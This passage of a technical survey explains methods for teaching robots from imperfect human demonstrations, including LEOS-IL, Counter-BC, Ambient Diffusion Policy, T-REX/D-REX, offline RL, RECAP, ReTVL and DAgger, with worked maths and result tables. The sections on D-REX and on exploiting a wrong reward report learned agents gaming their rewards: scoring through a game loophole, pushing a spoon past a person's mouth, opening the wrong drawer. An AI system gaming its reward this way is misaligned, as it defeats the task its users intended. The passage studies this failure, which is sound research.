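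### LEOS-IL, step by step

LEOS-IL, the method in *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), assumes only that all demonstrators mix the same good behaviour with the same unknown poor behaviour, in different proportions. It drops the assumption that poor behaviour is random.

Suppose an action has a probability of 0.8 under good behaviour and 0.2 under poor behaviour. For a demonstrator with expertise $\rho$, Bayes' rule gives

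$$P(\text{good} \mid a) = \frac{0.8\rho}{0.8\rho + 0.2(1-\rho)}.$$

At $\rho = 0.9$ this is 0.72/0.74, or about 0.97. At $\rho = 0.5$ it is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80, and at $\rho = 0.1$ it is only about 0.31. So the same movement is almost certainly good when one person makes it and probably poor when another does. LEOS-IL gives each action an optimality score $f$, calculated as if the demonstrator's expertise were 0.5, and keeps a separate expertise level for each person. The action in this example therefore scores 0.8 whoever performed it.

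Neither the scores nor the expertise levels are known at the start, but the identities are. If everyone recorded the same amount, the probability that an action came from demonstrator $i$ is proportional to

$$\rho_i f + (1-\rho_i)(1-f).$$

With two demonstrators of expertise 0.9 and 0.5, an action with score $f = 0.8$ gives 0.74 and 0.50, so there is a 60% chance that the better one produced it. An action with $f = 0.2$ gives 0.26 and 0.50, which lowers the chance to 34%. The algorithm uses this calculation in reverse. If a classifier attributes an action to the better demonstrator with probability 60%, the action's score must be about 0.8.

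1. Give each demonstrator a random expertise level between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. Train a network to output $f$ for each state and action. The formula turns $f$ into a prediction of who made the recording, and training adjusts the network until these predictions fit.
3. Set each demonstrator's expertise to the share of their actions that score above 0.5.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, in the experiments for 50 or 100 passes through the data.
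5. If the expertise levels come out nearly equal, start again from new random values.
6. Ask an expert whether a few of the actions are labelled correctly. If most are wrong, replace every $f$ by $1-f$ and every $\rho_i$ by $1-\rho_i$.

Step 6 is necessary because, as with the mixture model earlier, that replacement doesn't change any prediction about who recorded what, so more recordings would not help. Pan and colleagues asked for five checks, but one worked about as well. Step 5 guards against the case where all the expertise levels are equal. The formula then gives everyone the same probability whatever $f$ is, so the identities contain no information about quality.

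The agent then trains in simulation, with $-\log(1-f)$ as its reward. The scoring network also keeps training during this stage, using the agent's own actions as examples of poor behaviour. In the experiments, this stage took about three million steps.

Pan and colleagues tested this on four simulated bodies learning to move. Six artificial demonstrators each supplied 5,000 state-action pairs, some from a fully trained controller and the rest from an early version of it. The table gives average rewards. WGAIL is a form of GAIL that estimates weights without labels. The last column shows results for GAIL trained only on the good data, which a real factory could not identify.

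| Body | Expertise | Behaviour cloning | ILEED | WGAIL | LEOS-IL | GAIL, good part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.1–0.9 | 1,342 | 1,428 | 1,744 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1–0.9 | 2,318 | 1,526 | 4,336 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer | 0.1–0.9 | 21 | 17 | 116 | 305 | 294 |
| Walker2d | 0.1–0.9 | 308 | 440 | 665 | 3,959 | 3,703 |
| Ant | 0.05–0.15 | 1,473 | 1,377 | 972 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
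| HalfCheetah | 0.05–0.15 | 3,754 | 3,768 | 3,976 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer | 0.05–0.15 | 28 | 34 | 49 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker2d | 0.05–0.15 | 437 | 605 | 704 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

When the demonstrators' expertise was between 0.1 and 0.9, the estimated levels were off by less than 0.004 on average, and the network labelled at least 99.9% of the actions correctly. When it was between 0.05 and 0.15, the demonstrators were poor and hard to tell apart. LEOS-IL still ranked them correctly but overestimated their expertise by roughly 0.03 to 0.13. On Walker2d, only 43% of the actions it first labelled good were good. Retraining the network during practice raised this to 92%.

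Some of the advantage in the table comes from the practice, which behaviour cloning and ILEED don't use. In the 0.1–0.9 test on Swimmer, ILEED's best policy scored 345, more than LEOS-IL, but its last five policies averaged 17, and identifying the best one requires a reward signal.

The test was also easier than a factory would be. The artificial demonstrators differed only in how they mixed the same two controllers, so any difference between them was related to quality. Real operators also differ in style, and if the network learns to recognise one of them by an unusual grip, neither answer in step 6 makes the scores right. Pan and colleagues also set the share of data that the algorithm treats as good during practice to the true share. On Ant with low expertise, raising it from the true 10% to 20% cut the reward from 5,932 to 1,757, while lowering it to 5% did almost no harm, so a factory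 should guess low if it has to guess.

### Inferring what the person meant

All these weights have a common limit, since they can make a recorded action count for more or less but cannot replace it with a better one. Sagheb and Losey's Counterfactual Behavior Cloning, or Counter-BC, lets the agent learn actions that nobody recorded. Around each recorded action it draws a set $C(s,a)$ of all the actions within a distance $\Delta$, any of which the person might have intended. It then minimises

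$$\sum_{(s,a)} \sum_{a' \in C(s,a)} -\hat{\pi}(a' \mid s)\,\log \pi(a' \mid s),$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the policy restricted to $C(s,a)$ and rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. The loss is lowest when the policy puts nearly all its probability on a single action inside the set, and it makes no difference which one. Over the whole dataset, this favours a simple and consistent policy that stays close to what people did.

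Suppose three operators in the same state lower the gripper by 3, 5 and 7 mm. With $\Delta$ = 2 mm, the only movement within $\Delta$ of all three recordings is 5 mm down, so the agent learns to make it every time. With $\Delta$ = 10 mm, any movement between 13 mm down and 3 mm up is within $\Delta$ of all three, so an arm that never moves would do equally well on the loss. Using real people's data, Sagheb and Losey found that a moderate $\Delta$ improved the policy, but too large a $\Delta$ could make it worse than ordinary behaviour cloning. They recommend starting with a small $\Delta$ and increasing it gradually, but that requires testing a policy at each value.

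The method also assumes that everyone was trying to convey the same policy. In the earlier example of the post, half the operators steer 30° to each side, so with a $\Delta$ of 30° the only action that fits all the recordings is to drive straight into the post. The method also does not remove a habit that all the operators share, because the habitual action already fits the recordings.

In the test on a real robot arm, 20 people each used a joystick to make the arm play air hockey for two minutes. The researchers pooled the recordings and trained policies on samples of 200 to 3,200 state-action pairs. Over 50 trials per method, Counter-BC hit the puck more often than behaviour cloning, ILEED and a method that concentrates on the most common actions. In simulation, that last method sometimes did better when the demonstrator usually acted perfectly and occasionally at random, because the most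 common action was then the right one.

### Using poor data at some noise levels only

A demonstration can be only partly useful, with a good plan carried out clumsily or the wrong plan carried out skilfully. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (Wei, Pfaff and colleagues, 2026) exploits how diffusion policies work to learn only from the useful part.

A diffusion policy produces a short sequence of future actions by starting from random numbers and removing noise in steps. To train it, one takes a recorded sequence $A_0$, adds noise of a random strength, and has a network $h$ reconstruct the original from the noisy version and the observation $O$:

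$$A_t = A_0 + \sigma_t Z, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|h(A_t, O, t) - A_0\big\|^2.$$

$Z$ is standard Gaussian noise, and its strength $\sigma_t$ grows with $t$. The squared error still makes the network predict an average, but only over the recorded sequences that could have led to this noisy one. Once a partly denoised path leans left of the post, the average is a path on the left, so the policy can represent both routes.

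Noise hides small differences first. If an expert and a novice give commands that differ by 2 mm, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 mm, the best possible guess about who gave a command is right 84% of the time. With a standard deviation of 20 mm, it is right 52% of the time. Wei and colleagues found that broad, slow movements carry most of the energy in robot data, so strong noise hides jitter and fine finger movements but leaves the general route visible. At high noise, the network therefore learns the route, and a shaky demonstration that goes to the right place is as useful at that noise level as a smooth one.

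At low noise, the route is already clear and the network only has to clean up details, relying mostly on neighbouring actions in the sequence. A demonstration that grasps well but puts the object in the wrong place can help at this stage. At intermediate noise levels, its fault would be visible. Training therefore uses good data at every noise level and poor data only below a limit $t_{\max}$ or above a limit $t_{\min}$. One can find both limits by trial and error. For $t_{\min}$, one can also train a classifier to tell noisy good data from noisy poor data, then set the limit at the noise level where the classifier starts to fail.

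The table compares the success rates of three policies: one trained on only the good data, one trained on all the data with the best fixed weights, and Ambient Diffusion Policy.

| Task | Poor data | Good data only | Everything, weighted | Ambient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot in a maze | Jittery paths | 57.5% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Seven-jointed arm among shelves | Jittery paths | 46.0% | 59.9% | 65.9% |
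| Sorting blocks by colour | Blocks put in the wrong bins | 61.0% | 22.7% | 93.3% |

In the maze, weighting succeeded as often, but its paths were twice as rough by Wei and colleagues' measure. In the sorting task, 50 demonstrations were correct and 200 had the colours reversed. With weighting, the robot learned to grasp well but sorted the blocks wrongly. Using the reversed demonstrations only at low noise improved its grasping, and 98% of the blocks it placed still went into the correct bin.

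Wei and colleagues then used up to 48 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of recordings from many robots, as the poor data. With 35 good demonstrations of building a tower from blocks, Ambient Diffusion Policy built towers up to 33% taller than weighting did and up to 84% taller than training on the good data alone did. The 33% figure comes from 20 attempts per policy. For clearing a table, the gain over weighting was at most 12%.

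These tests define "poor" broadly. Much of Open X-Embodiment counts as poor because it shows other robots or other tasks, and a planning program generated the jittery paths, so the evidence that the method would help with unskilled operators is indirect. The user also has to decide which data are good. The method doesn't yet handle differences in what the robot sees, and the proofs behind it cover only Gaussian data.

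### Does filtering waste data?

Wei and colleagues call filtering wasteful. They cite Dexora, a system that improved after discarding 80% of its demonstrations, as an example of filtering, and contrast it with their own gains from adding rough demonstrations.

Zhang and colleagues used a smoothness screen to pick the clean examples for the discriminator, and trained the final policy on all the real demonstrations, with weights. Compared with unweighted training, weighting raised success from 85% to 95% at putting corn on a plate, and from 55% to 80% at lifting a basket with two hands. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, so differences this large would occur by chance about 60% and 18% of the time, respectively, even if weighting had no effect. The robot's movements also became smoother, as expected when the clean set is chosen for smoothness. The experiment is modest evidence for weighting,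 but it provides no evidence about discarding the less smooth demonstrations, because no policy was trained on the smooth ones alone.

The microwave test with older adults is better evidence for filtering, because discarding the worst-scoring recordings more than doubled success. But when the same researchers tested CUPID, training on the selected half of the data gave slightly worse results than training on all of it.

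Both views can be right, depending on how much good data there is. In the maze, 50 smooth paths left much of the space uncovered, and 5,000 rough ones filled the gaps. In the table-clearing test, the policy trained only on good data completed 68% of the task with 50 demonstrations and 80% with 150. Wei and colleagues note that the extra data helped relatively less with the larger set.

The kind of fault also matters, because Ambient Diffusion Policy needs poor demonstrations to get either the route or the details right. A recording in which the operator wanders about and then drops the gear gets neither right, so it isn't safe to use at any noise level. If a factory has 50 clean demonstrations and several hundred clumsy ones that still get the gear onto the shaft, it has good reason to use the clumsy ones at high noise. If it has several hundred clean ones and the rest end with the gear on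 the floor, discarding the failures is simpler and probably loses little.

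## Training an agent to outperform its demonstrators

Filtering and weighting can bring an agent close to the best behaviour in its recordings. To surpass that behaviour, the agent needs some indication of which results are better. People can rank demonstrations or record how each attempt turned out, or the agent can practise and learn from its own successes and failures.

### Why imitation stops at the demonstrator

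If three operators average 60 steps per gear, an agent that perfectly imitates their pooled demonstrations also averages 60. Always taking the operators' most common action removes random slips, but it won't find a faster seating method that none of them used.

Inverse reinforcement learning first infers a reward function from the demonstrations and then trains a policy to maximise it. In principle, an agent that knew what the operators wanted could find a better way to achieve it. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) explain in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that this seldom happened because the usual methods look for a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal. If the operators work slowly, the inferred reward has to make working slowly nearly optimal too.

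### Rewards from ranked demonstrations

Their method, T-REX, looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. A person sorts the recordings from worst to best. A neural network then gives each state a reward $\hat r_\theta(s)$, and the predicted return $\hat J(\tau)$ of a trajectory $\tau$ is the sum of these rewards. The probability that a person prefers trajectory $j$ to trajectory $i$ is modelled as

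$$P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j) = \frac{e^{\hat J(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat J(\tau_i)} + e^{\hat J(\tau_j)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat J(\tau_j) - \hat J(\tau_i))}}.$$

If the predicted returns are 5 and 3, the chance that the first is preferred is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 88%. Returns of 105 and 103 give the same answer, since only the difference counts. Training adjusts the network to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \log P(\tau_i \prec \tau_j).$$

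In the example, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the person preferred the first trajectory and 2.13 if they preferred the second. A reward of zero everywhere would make any demonstration look optimal, but it gives each trajectory in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. This adds 0.69 to the loss for every pair, so a reward that fits the ranking has a lower loss.

Suppose three demonstrations took 80, 60 and 40 steps, and the slower ones spent longer with the gear out of line with the shaft. A reward of −1 for each misaligned state fits a ranking from fastest to slowest. A new attempt with fewer misaligned states than any of the demonstrations would score higher than all three. Reinforcement learning can then find such an attempt. The agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that score highly under the learned reward.

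Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari video games, with 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained agents. For most games, they cut the demonstrations into 6,000 pairs of short clips. The best of three training runs beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, but 0 in Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games that neither side clearly won.

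In these tests, the demonstrations were ranked by their true scores. When crowd workers compared videos instead, only 63–88% of their rankings were correct, but T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. On a simulated hopping robot, it tolerated up to about 15% incorrectly ranked pairs. It could also learn a useful reward when the trajectories were ranked by the order in which a learning agent had produced them. A factory could try this with a novice's recordings, provided the novice improved over time.

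### Rankings from added noise

D-REX, from Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, needs no person to do the ranking:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations by behaviour cloning.
2. Run the clone at several noise levels. At noise level $\epsilon$, it takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and its usual action otherwise.
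3. Rank runs with less noise above runs with more.
4. Learn a reward from this ranking with T-REX, then train a policy on it.

The method assumes that the clone is better than random behaviour and gets steadily worse as noise increases. If the gripper stays aligned in clean runs and drifts in noisy ones, the reward network learns to give alignment a higher reward. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine simulated robot tasks and Atari games. In one of the eight, Q\*bert, it exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. The score was genuine, but whether it shows better play depends on what the score was meant to measure.

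Brown and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator, when the learned reward is a weighted sum of features:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\mathcal{D}) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible policy. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how much the trained policy differs from the best policy in the features it encounters, $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward error of 0.01 adds 2 to the right side. The condition is easiest to meet with poor demonstrators, because the left side is larger for them. But it depends on the worst error in any state, including states that no ranked run visited.

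Pan and colleagues object that more noise may not steadily lower performance in complex tasks. This could mislead D-REX when demonstrators share a bad habit. For example, if most operators knock the gear against the shaft, the clone does too, but adding random actions makes it knock less. Because D-REX ranks the noisier runs lower, its reward network may learn that knocking is good.

### Successors to T-REX and D-REX

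Both methods are now mainly of historical interest, but later work still uses their pairwise formula. *SPLASH!* (2025) builds on D-REX for long tasks, where T-REX performs poorly. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) replaces pairwise comparisons with ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". Its method matched or beat earlier rating and preference methods on simulated robots.

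A single ranking also fits some groups of people badly. One operator may be good at picking up gears and another at seating them, with neither better overall. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) instead ask for an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy, and keep every reward that satisfies all the limits. They construct cases in which their set of rewards comes arbitrarily close to the right one, while a ranking method in the style of T-REX keeps a constant error. However, somebody has to set the limits, and one that is too strict can rule out the true reward.

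The most ambitious successor, *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), is a general-purpose vision-language model trained on more than a million trajectories from people and 21 kinds of robots. It estimates progress at each video frame and predicts which of two videos better completes a written instruction. Many of the training comparisons need no human judgement, because the training procedure creates them by pairing successes with failures, pairing videos of different tasks, or rewinding part of a successful video so that progress appears to reverse. In the paper's robot-learning experiments, policies that used Robometer succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as the best baseline.

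### How an agent exploits a wrong reward

A learned reward can rank recordings correctly and still produce a bad policy when used for training. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) trained reward networks on over 52,000 comparisons in three simulated tasks, then trained policies on the learned rewards.

| Task | New pairs ordered correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
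|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to give more reward for a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, which works as well as the actual distance while the spoon is in front of the face. But the signed distance turns negative past the mouth and keeps falling, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing policy than for the good one, so the problem was in the reward rather than the policy training.

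Large reward models make mistakes of this kind too. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a frontier model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, that gave full marks to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a problem that the usual checks miss. They trained a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's success score as the reward. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the share of attempts that failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When they instead used the simulator's record of task completion as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

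The explanation comes from a standard form of training that rewards high scores but penalises moving far from the initial policy $\pi_0$. Its best solution is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the score of attempt $\tau$ and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an arm picks up the right gear in 20% of attempts, the wrong gear in 15% and nothing in 65%, with average scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. With $\beta = 0.5$, and every attempt scoring its group's average, successes rise to 39% and wrong-gear attempts to 24%. Both take the place of attempts that achieved nothing, even though the reward model ranks the right gear above the wrong one.

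In the drawer test, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. A real robot arm also opened the wrong drawer more often after training on Robometer (24.2% of attempts) than after training on task completion (10.0%). To fix this, Luo and colleagues re-rendered each simulated attempt with the objects not named in the instruction back in their starting positions, and scored the new images. Success rose by 14.1 percentage points, but wrong-drawer failures also rose, by 1.9 points. A factory that trains on a learned reward should track each kind of failure separately, as well as the overall success rate.

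### When offline reinforcement learning beats cloning

Practising on a real robot arm is slow and can break things, so offline reinforcement learning tries to learn from rewards using only recordings. The rewards can come from a sensor or a learned model. *TROFI* (2025), for instance, uses T-REX to learn a reward from a ranked subset of the data, then uses that reward to label the whole dataset.

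The main advantage of offline reinforcement learning is that it can join good parts of different trajectories. Suppose one operator picks up a gear in 20 steps and seats it in 50, while another picks it up in 50 and seats it in 20. Both take 70 steps, and a clone that copies each of them half the time at each stage also averages 70. If both operators pass through the same state with the gear held above the shaft, offline reinforcement learning can combine the first pickup with the second seating and finish in 40 steps. It works backwards, setting the value of an action to its immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next state.

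Choosing the action with the highest estimated value also creates the main danger, which is that the agent may pick an action whose value it has overestimated. Suppose ten possible movements are all worth −30, but none appears in the recordings, and the network's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the ten estimates will average about −22, so the agent may prefer that movement to a recorded action correctly valued at −25. An agent that practised would try the movement and learn that it was worse, but an offline agent can't, and the inflated value spreads to its estimates for earlier states.

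Conservative methods therefore subtract a penalty. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, analyse the update

$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \hat r(s,a) - b(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a'),$$

where the penalty $b(s,a)$ shrinks as the recordings contain more examples of action $a$ in state $s$. They then compare upper bounds on how far each method falls short of the best policy. For tasks whose total reward is at most 1, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are

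$$\text{cloning: } (C^*-1)H + \frac{|\mathcal S| H}{N}, \qquad \text{offline RL: } \sqrt{\frac{C^* |\mathcal S| H}{N}} + \frac{C^* |\mathcal S| H}{N}.$$

$N$ is the number of recorded steps, $|\mathcal S|$ the number of states and $H$ the horizon. $C^*$ measures coverage, and is 1 if the data come from the best policy and 2 if the best policy takes some action in some state twice as often as the recordings contain it. More data shrinks every term except $(C^*-1)H$, which is the performance lost by copying imperfect people and grows with the length of the task.

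If the data come from a perfect expert, $C^* = 1$ and cloning does about as well as any offline method can in the worst case. Offline reinforcement learning outperforms cloning when the data are noisy, the task is long and the reward is sparse, such as a single signal for success. It can also do so on expert data if only a few states require exactly the right action. If the recordings lack an action that the best policy needs, $C^*$ is infinite and the bound provides no guarantee.

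In practice, the results are less clear-cut. Kumar and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Mandlekar and colleagues, in which cloning did better than offline reinforcement learning, even on imperfect data. Offline reinforcement learning also has more settings to tune, and on a real robot each setting needs a round of tests. A factory with several hundred clean demonstrations should start with cloning.

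### RECAP: learning from labelled experience

RECAP, the method behind the espresso-making robot in the first section, combines offline reinforcement learning with practice on the robot. Physical Intelligence published it in November 2025, and a version appeared at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in 2026. Training is difficult because a mistake may not cause a failure until much later. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a robot that grasps the espresso machine's filter holder at a bad angle may later fail to insert it, and training should correct the grasp rather than the insertion.

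A value function makes this possible. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward is −1 per step, with a large penalty at the end of a failed attempt, and a network learns to predict the total still to come from the camera images and the instruction. The advantage of the actions over the next $N$ steps is then

$$A(o_t, a_t) = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t),$$

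where $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$. If the value is −20 now and −12 five steps later, the advantage is −5 − 12 + 20 = 3, so the arm has gained three steps on what the value function predicted. If the value is only −18 five steps later, the advantage is −3.

RECAP turns this number into text. If the advantage is above a threshold for the task, the policy's input includes "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The policy still learns to predict the recorded action, with and without the label:

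$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a \mid I, o)\big].$$

Here $I$ is the label and $\alpha$ sets how much the labelled prediction counts. At run time the label is always positive. Suppose a plain clone lowers the gripper 90% of the time and shifts it sideways 10% of the time. In the recordings, 80% of the lowering actions and 10% of the shifts were labelled positive. By Bayes' rule, the policy given a positive label lowers the gripper with probability $0.72/(0.72+0.01)$, or about 99%. Poor actions stay in the training data with a different label, whereas weighting would largely discard them.

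The full procedure runs as follows:

1. Train the value function, and then the policy with labels, on demonstrations from many tasks and robots.
2. Fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of the target task, with every label set to positive.
3. Let the robot work. Record all attempts and their outcomes, with an expert watching some of them and taking over when needed.
4. Fine-tune the value function on all the data for the task and recompute the labels.
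5. Fine-tune the policy with these labels, starting again from the general model of step 1 to prevent drift. Repeat from step 3.

Amin and colleagues label every teleoperated correction as positive, regardless of the value function's prediction, even though corrections vary in quality. Training therefore treats a fumbled correction as good behaviour. They label the robot's own attempts by estimated advantage, so the robot can learn from these to work faster even when the corrections don't help it do so.

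The tests covered espresso making, laundry folding and box assembly on a two-armed robot. The main baseline was the same model after step 2, before it had any experience of its own on the task. The first section's gains in throughput (successes per hour) and failure rate are relative to this baseline and come from espresso making and a varied set of laundry. Final success rates exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. On T-shirts and shorts, the baseline already succeeded most of the time, and the gain was mainly in speed.

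Two rounds of entirely unassisted practice, with 300 attempts in each, raised T-shirt-folding throughput by 50%. Each round of box assembly used 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with interventions. Throughput fell at first, then doubled in the second round. In another test, the researchers laid out a shirt in a way that often made the baseline fold it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time.

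Two other ways of using the same laundry data did worse. Advantage-weighted regression, which copies high-advantage actions more strongly, produced a reasonably reliable but slow policy. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, was stable only with updates so small that it did not perform well. Leaving out the robot's unassisted attempts also lowered throughput.

These comparisons are strong evidence that policies improve when they learn from experience as well as demonstrations. But they compare policies with each other, not with the teleoperators, so they do not show that the robot outperformed the people who taught it. The robot also practised each task in the setting where the researchers tested it. The method still needs people to judge outcomes, reset the scene and sometimes intervene, and each round of fine-tuning took about 200 GPU-hours on average.

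### Learning from where people tried again

A value function that mainly tracks progress can miss small mistakes. If an operator misaligns a block, lifts it and tries again, the recording still ends in success, and a simple progress estimate rises throughout. In *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) use these retries as a training signal. In their method, ReTVL, a person marks when each correction begins. ReTVL then trains the value function on the assumption that the value is lower around that moment than shortly before or after it.

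The loss has the same pairwise form as T-REX, applied to moments within one recording:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\,w \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{V(h^+) - V(h^-)}{T}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

$h^+$ is the moment that should have the higher value, $h^-$ is the one that should have the lower, and $T$ sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference. The weight $w$ is smaller when $h^+$ is further from the mark, because the start of the mistake is less certain. Outside retries, the network learns ordinary progress from 0 to 1.

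Behaviour cloning then weights each short stretch of actions by how much the value rose during it. A stretch with an average rise gets a weight of 0.5, one at least two standard deviations above average gets 1, and one at least two below gets 0. So the policy learns little from the misaligned block and more from the recovery.

Qin and colleagues marked retries in a set of 30 recordings per task, trained the value function on these, and used it to weight a larger set of 80 or 200 recordings. The table gives success rates over 20 attempts per task on a real robot arm.

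| Task | Plain cloning | Weighted by RECAP-style values | Weighted by ReTVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a spoon | 60% | 65% | 85% |
| Stack blocks | 45% | 80% | 95% |
| Fold a towel | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Average | 41% | 63% | 80% |

ReTVL gave an average weight of 0.11 to actions that people had marked as bad, while the RECAP-style values gave them 0.54. This supports the proposed explanation for ReTVL's higher success rates. The difference in success rates on any single task could be due to chance, but that is unlikely for the difference over all 80 attempts.

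However, the comparison covers only part of RECAP. Qin and colleagues built their own version of RECAP's value function and used it to weight recordings, but the policy received no advantage labels and the robot did not practise. ReTVL in this form can suppress the mistakes in a dataset, but it cannot discover actions that nobody recorded.

The two methods could complement each other, because each takeover also indicates that something had gone wrong. RECAP labels the correction as good and relies on the value function to find the earlier mistake. ReTVL would directly give lower values to the actions just before the takeover. But ReTVL also assumes that the situation improves once the correction begins, so an operator who makes things worse would mislead both methods.

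## Deciding whether recorded demonstrations are enough

A robot arm trained on good demonstrations can still fail, because the demonstrations contain few examples of recovering from a mistake. A factory with this problem can record more demonstrations of the same kind, ask a person what the arm should do in the situations it ends up in, or deliberately disturb the demonstrations so that they include recoveries.

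### How small mistakes compound

Suppose a clone picks a wrong action in 1% of steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of completing a 100-step episode without one is $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$. But errors compound, because a wrong action can carry the arm into a state that no operator recorded, where further errors are more likely. This makes them harder to tolerate than if each affected only one step.

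The damage grows faster than the length of the task. In the worst case, the arm never recovers and wastes every step from its first error onwards. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, it loses 4.9 steps on average in an episode of 100 steps and 18.8 in an episode of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a general bound for an episode of $H$ steps. If the loss at each step is at most 1, and the clone errs at a rate $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits, its expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most $H^2\epsilon$.

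Their experiments also show why more recordings may not help. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a clone trained on a person's steering kept falling off the track no matter how many laps they added, because the laps were nearly all alike. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that jumped over obstacles from a distance. The clone often got stuck right against an obstacle, because no recording showed how to get past it from there.

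### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), is the standard way to correct an agent during training:

1. Record demonstrations and train a first policy on them.
2. Run the current policy. In early rounds, the expert can take over a random share of the steps, so that a poor policy doesn't spend the whole run in hopeless states.
3. For every state in the run, ask the expert which action they would have taken.
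4. Add these states and answers to all the earlier data.
5. Train a new policy on everything and return to step 2. After the last round, keep the policy that does best in validation.

If the arm stops 4 mm left of the gear, the new training example pairs that position with "move 4 mm right". In the racing game, with about 1,000 labelled images per round, DAgger's policy almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

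How much DAgger helps depends on recoverability, usually written $\mu$. This is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert acts from then on:

$$\mu = \max_{s,a,h}\big(Q_h^{\pi^\star}(s,\pi^\star(s)) - Q_h^{\pi^\star}(s,a)\big)_+.$$

The subscript + means that an action better than the expert's counts as zero. If the worst possible slip takes the operator 10 extra steps to undo, $\mu = 10$. If a slip early in a 200-step episode can knock the gear out of reach, $\mu$ is close to 200.

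A policy with error rate $\epsilon$ in the states it visits itself has regret of at most $\mu H \epsilon$. With $\mu = 5$ and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is 0.5 steps for an episode of 100 steps and 1 step for an episode of 200, so doubling the length only doubles the bound. When mistakes cannot be corrected, $\mu$ can be as large as $H$, and the bound is then no better than the one for cloning.

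### When cloning does just as well

For years, the comparison between $H^2$ and $\mu H$ was the standard argument for interaction. Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that much of the gap came from how cloning had been analysed. In the table, $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $n$ is the number of demonstrations or labelled episodes, and $L$ is the logarithm of the number of policies the learner can choose from. The table omits constants and the allowance for unlucky samples.

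| Method | Bound on regret | Growth if every step carries reward ($R = H$) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, classical analysis | $RHL/n$ | $H^2$ |
| DAgger | $\mu H L/n$ | $\mu H$ |
| Cloning with log loss | $RL/n$ | $H$ |

The last row applies only if the expert is deterministic and the policy class contains the expert's policy. Its growth with $H$ also depends on using one policy for all time steps, as a single neural network usually does. Using a separate policy for each step would make $L$ itself grow with $H$ and make the overall growth quadratic again.

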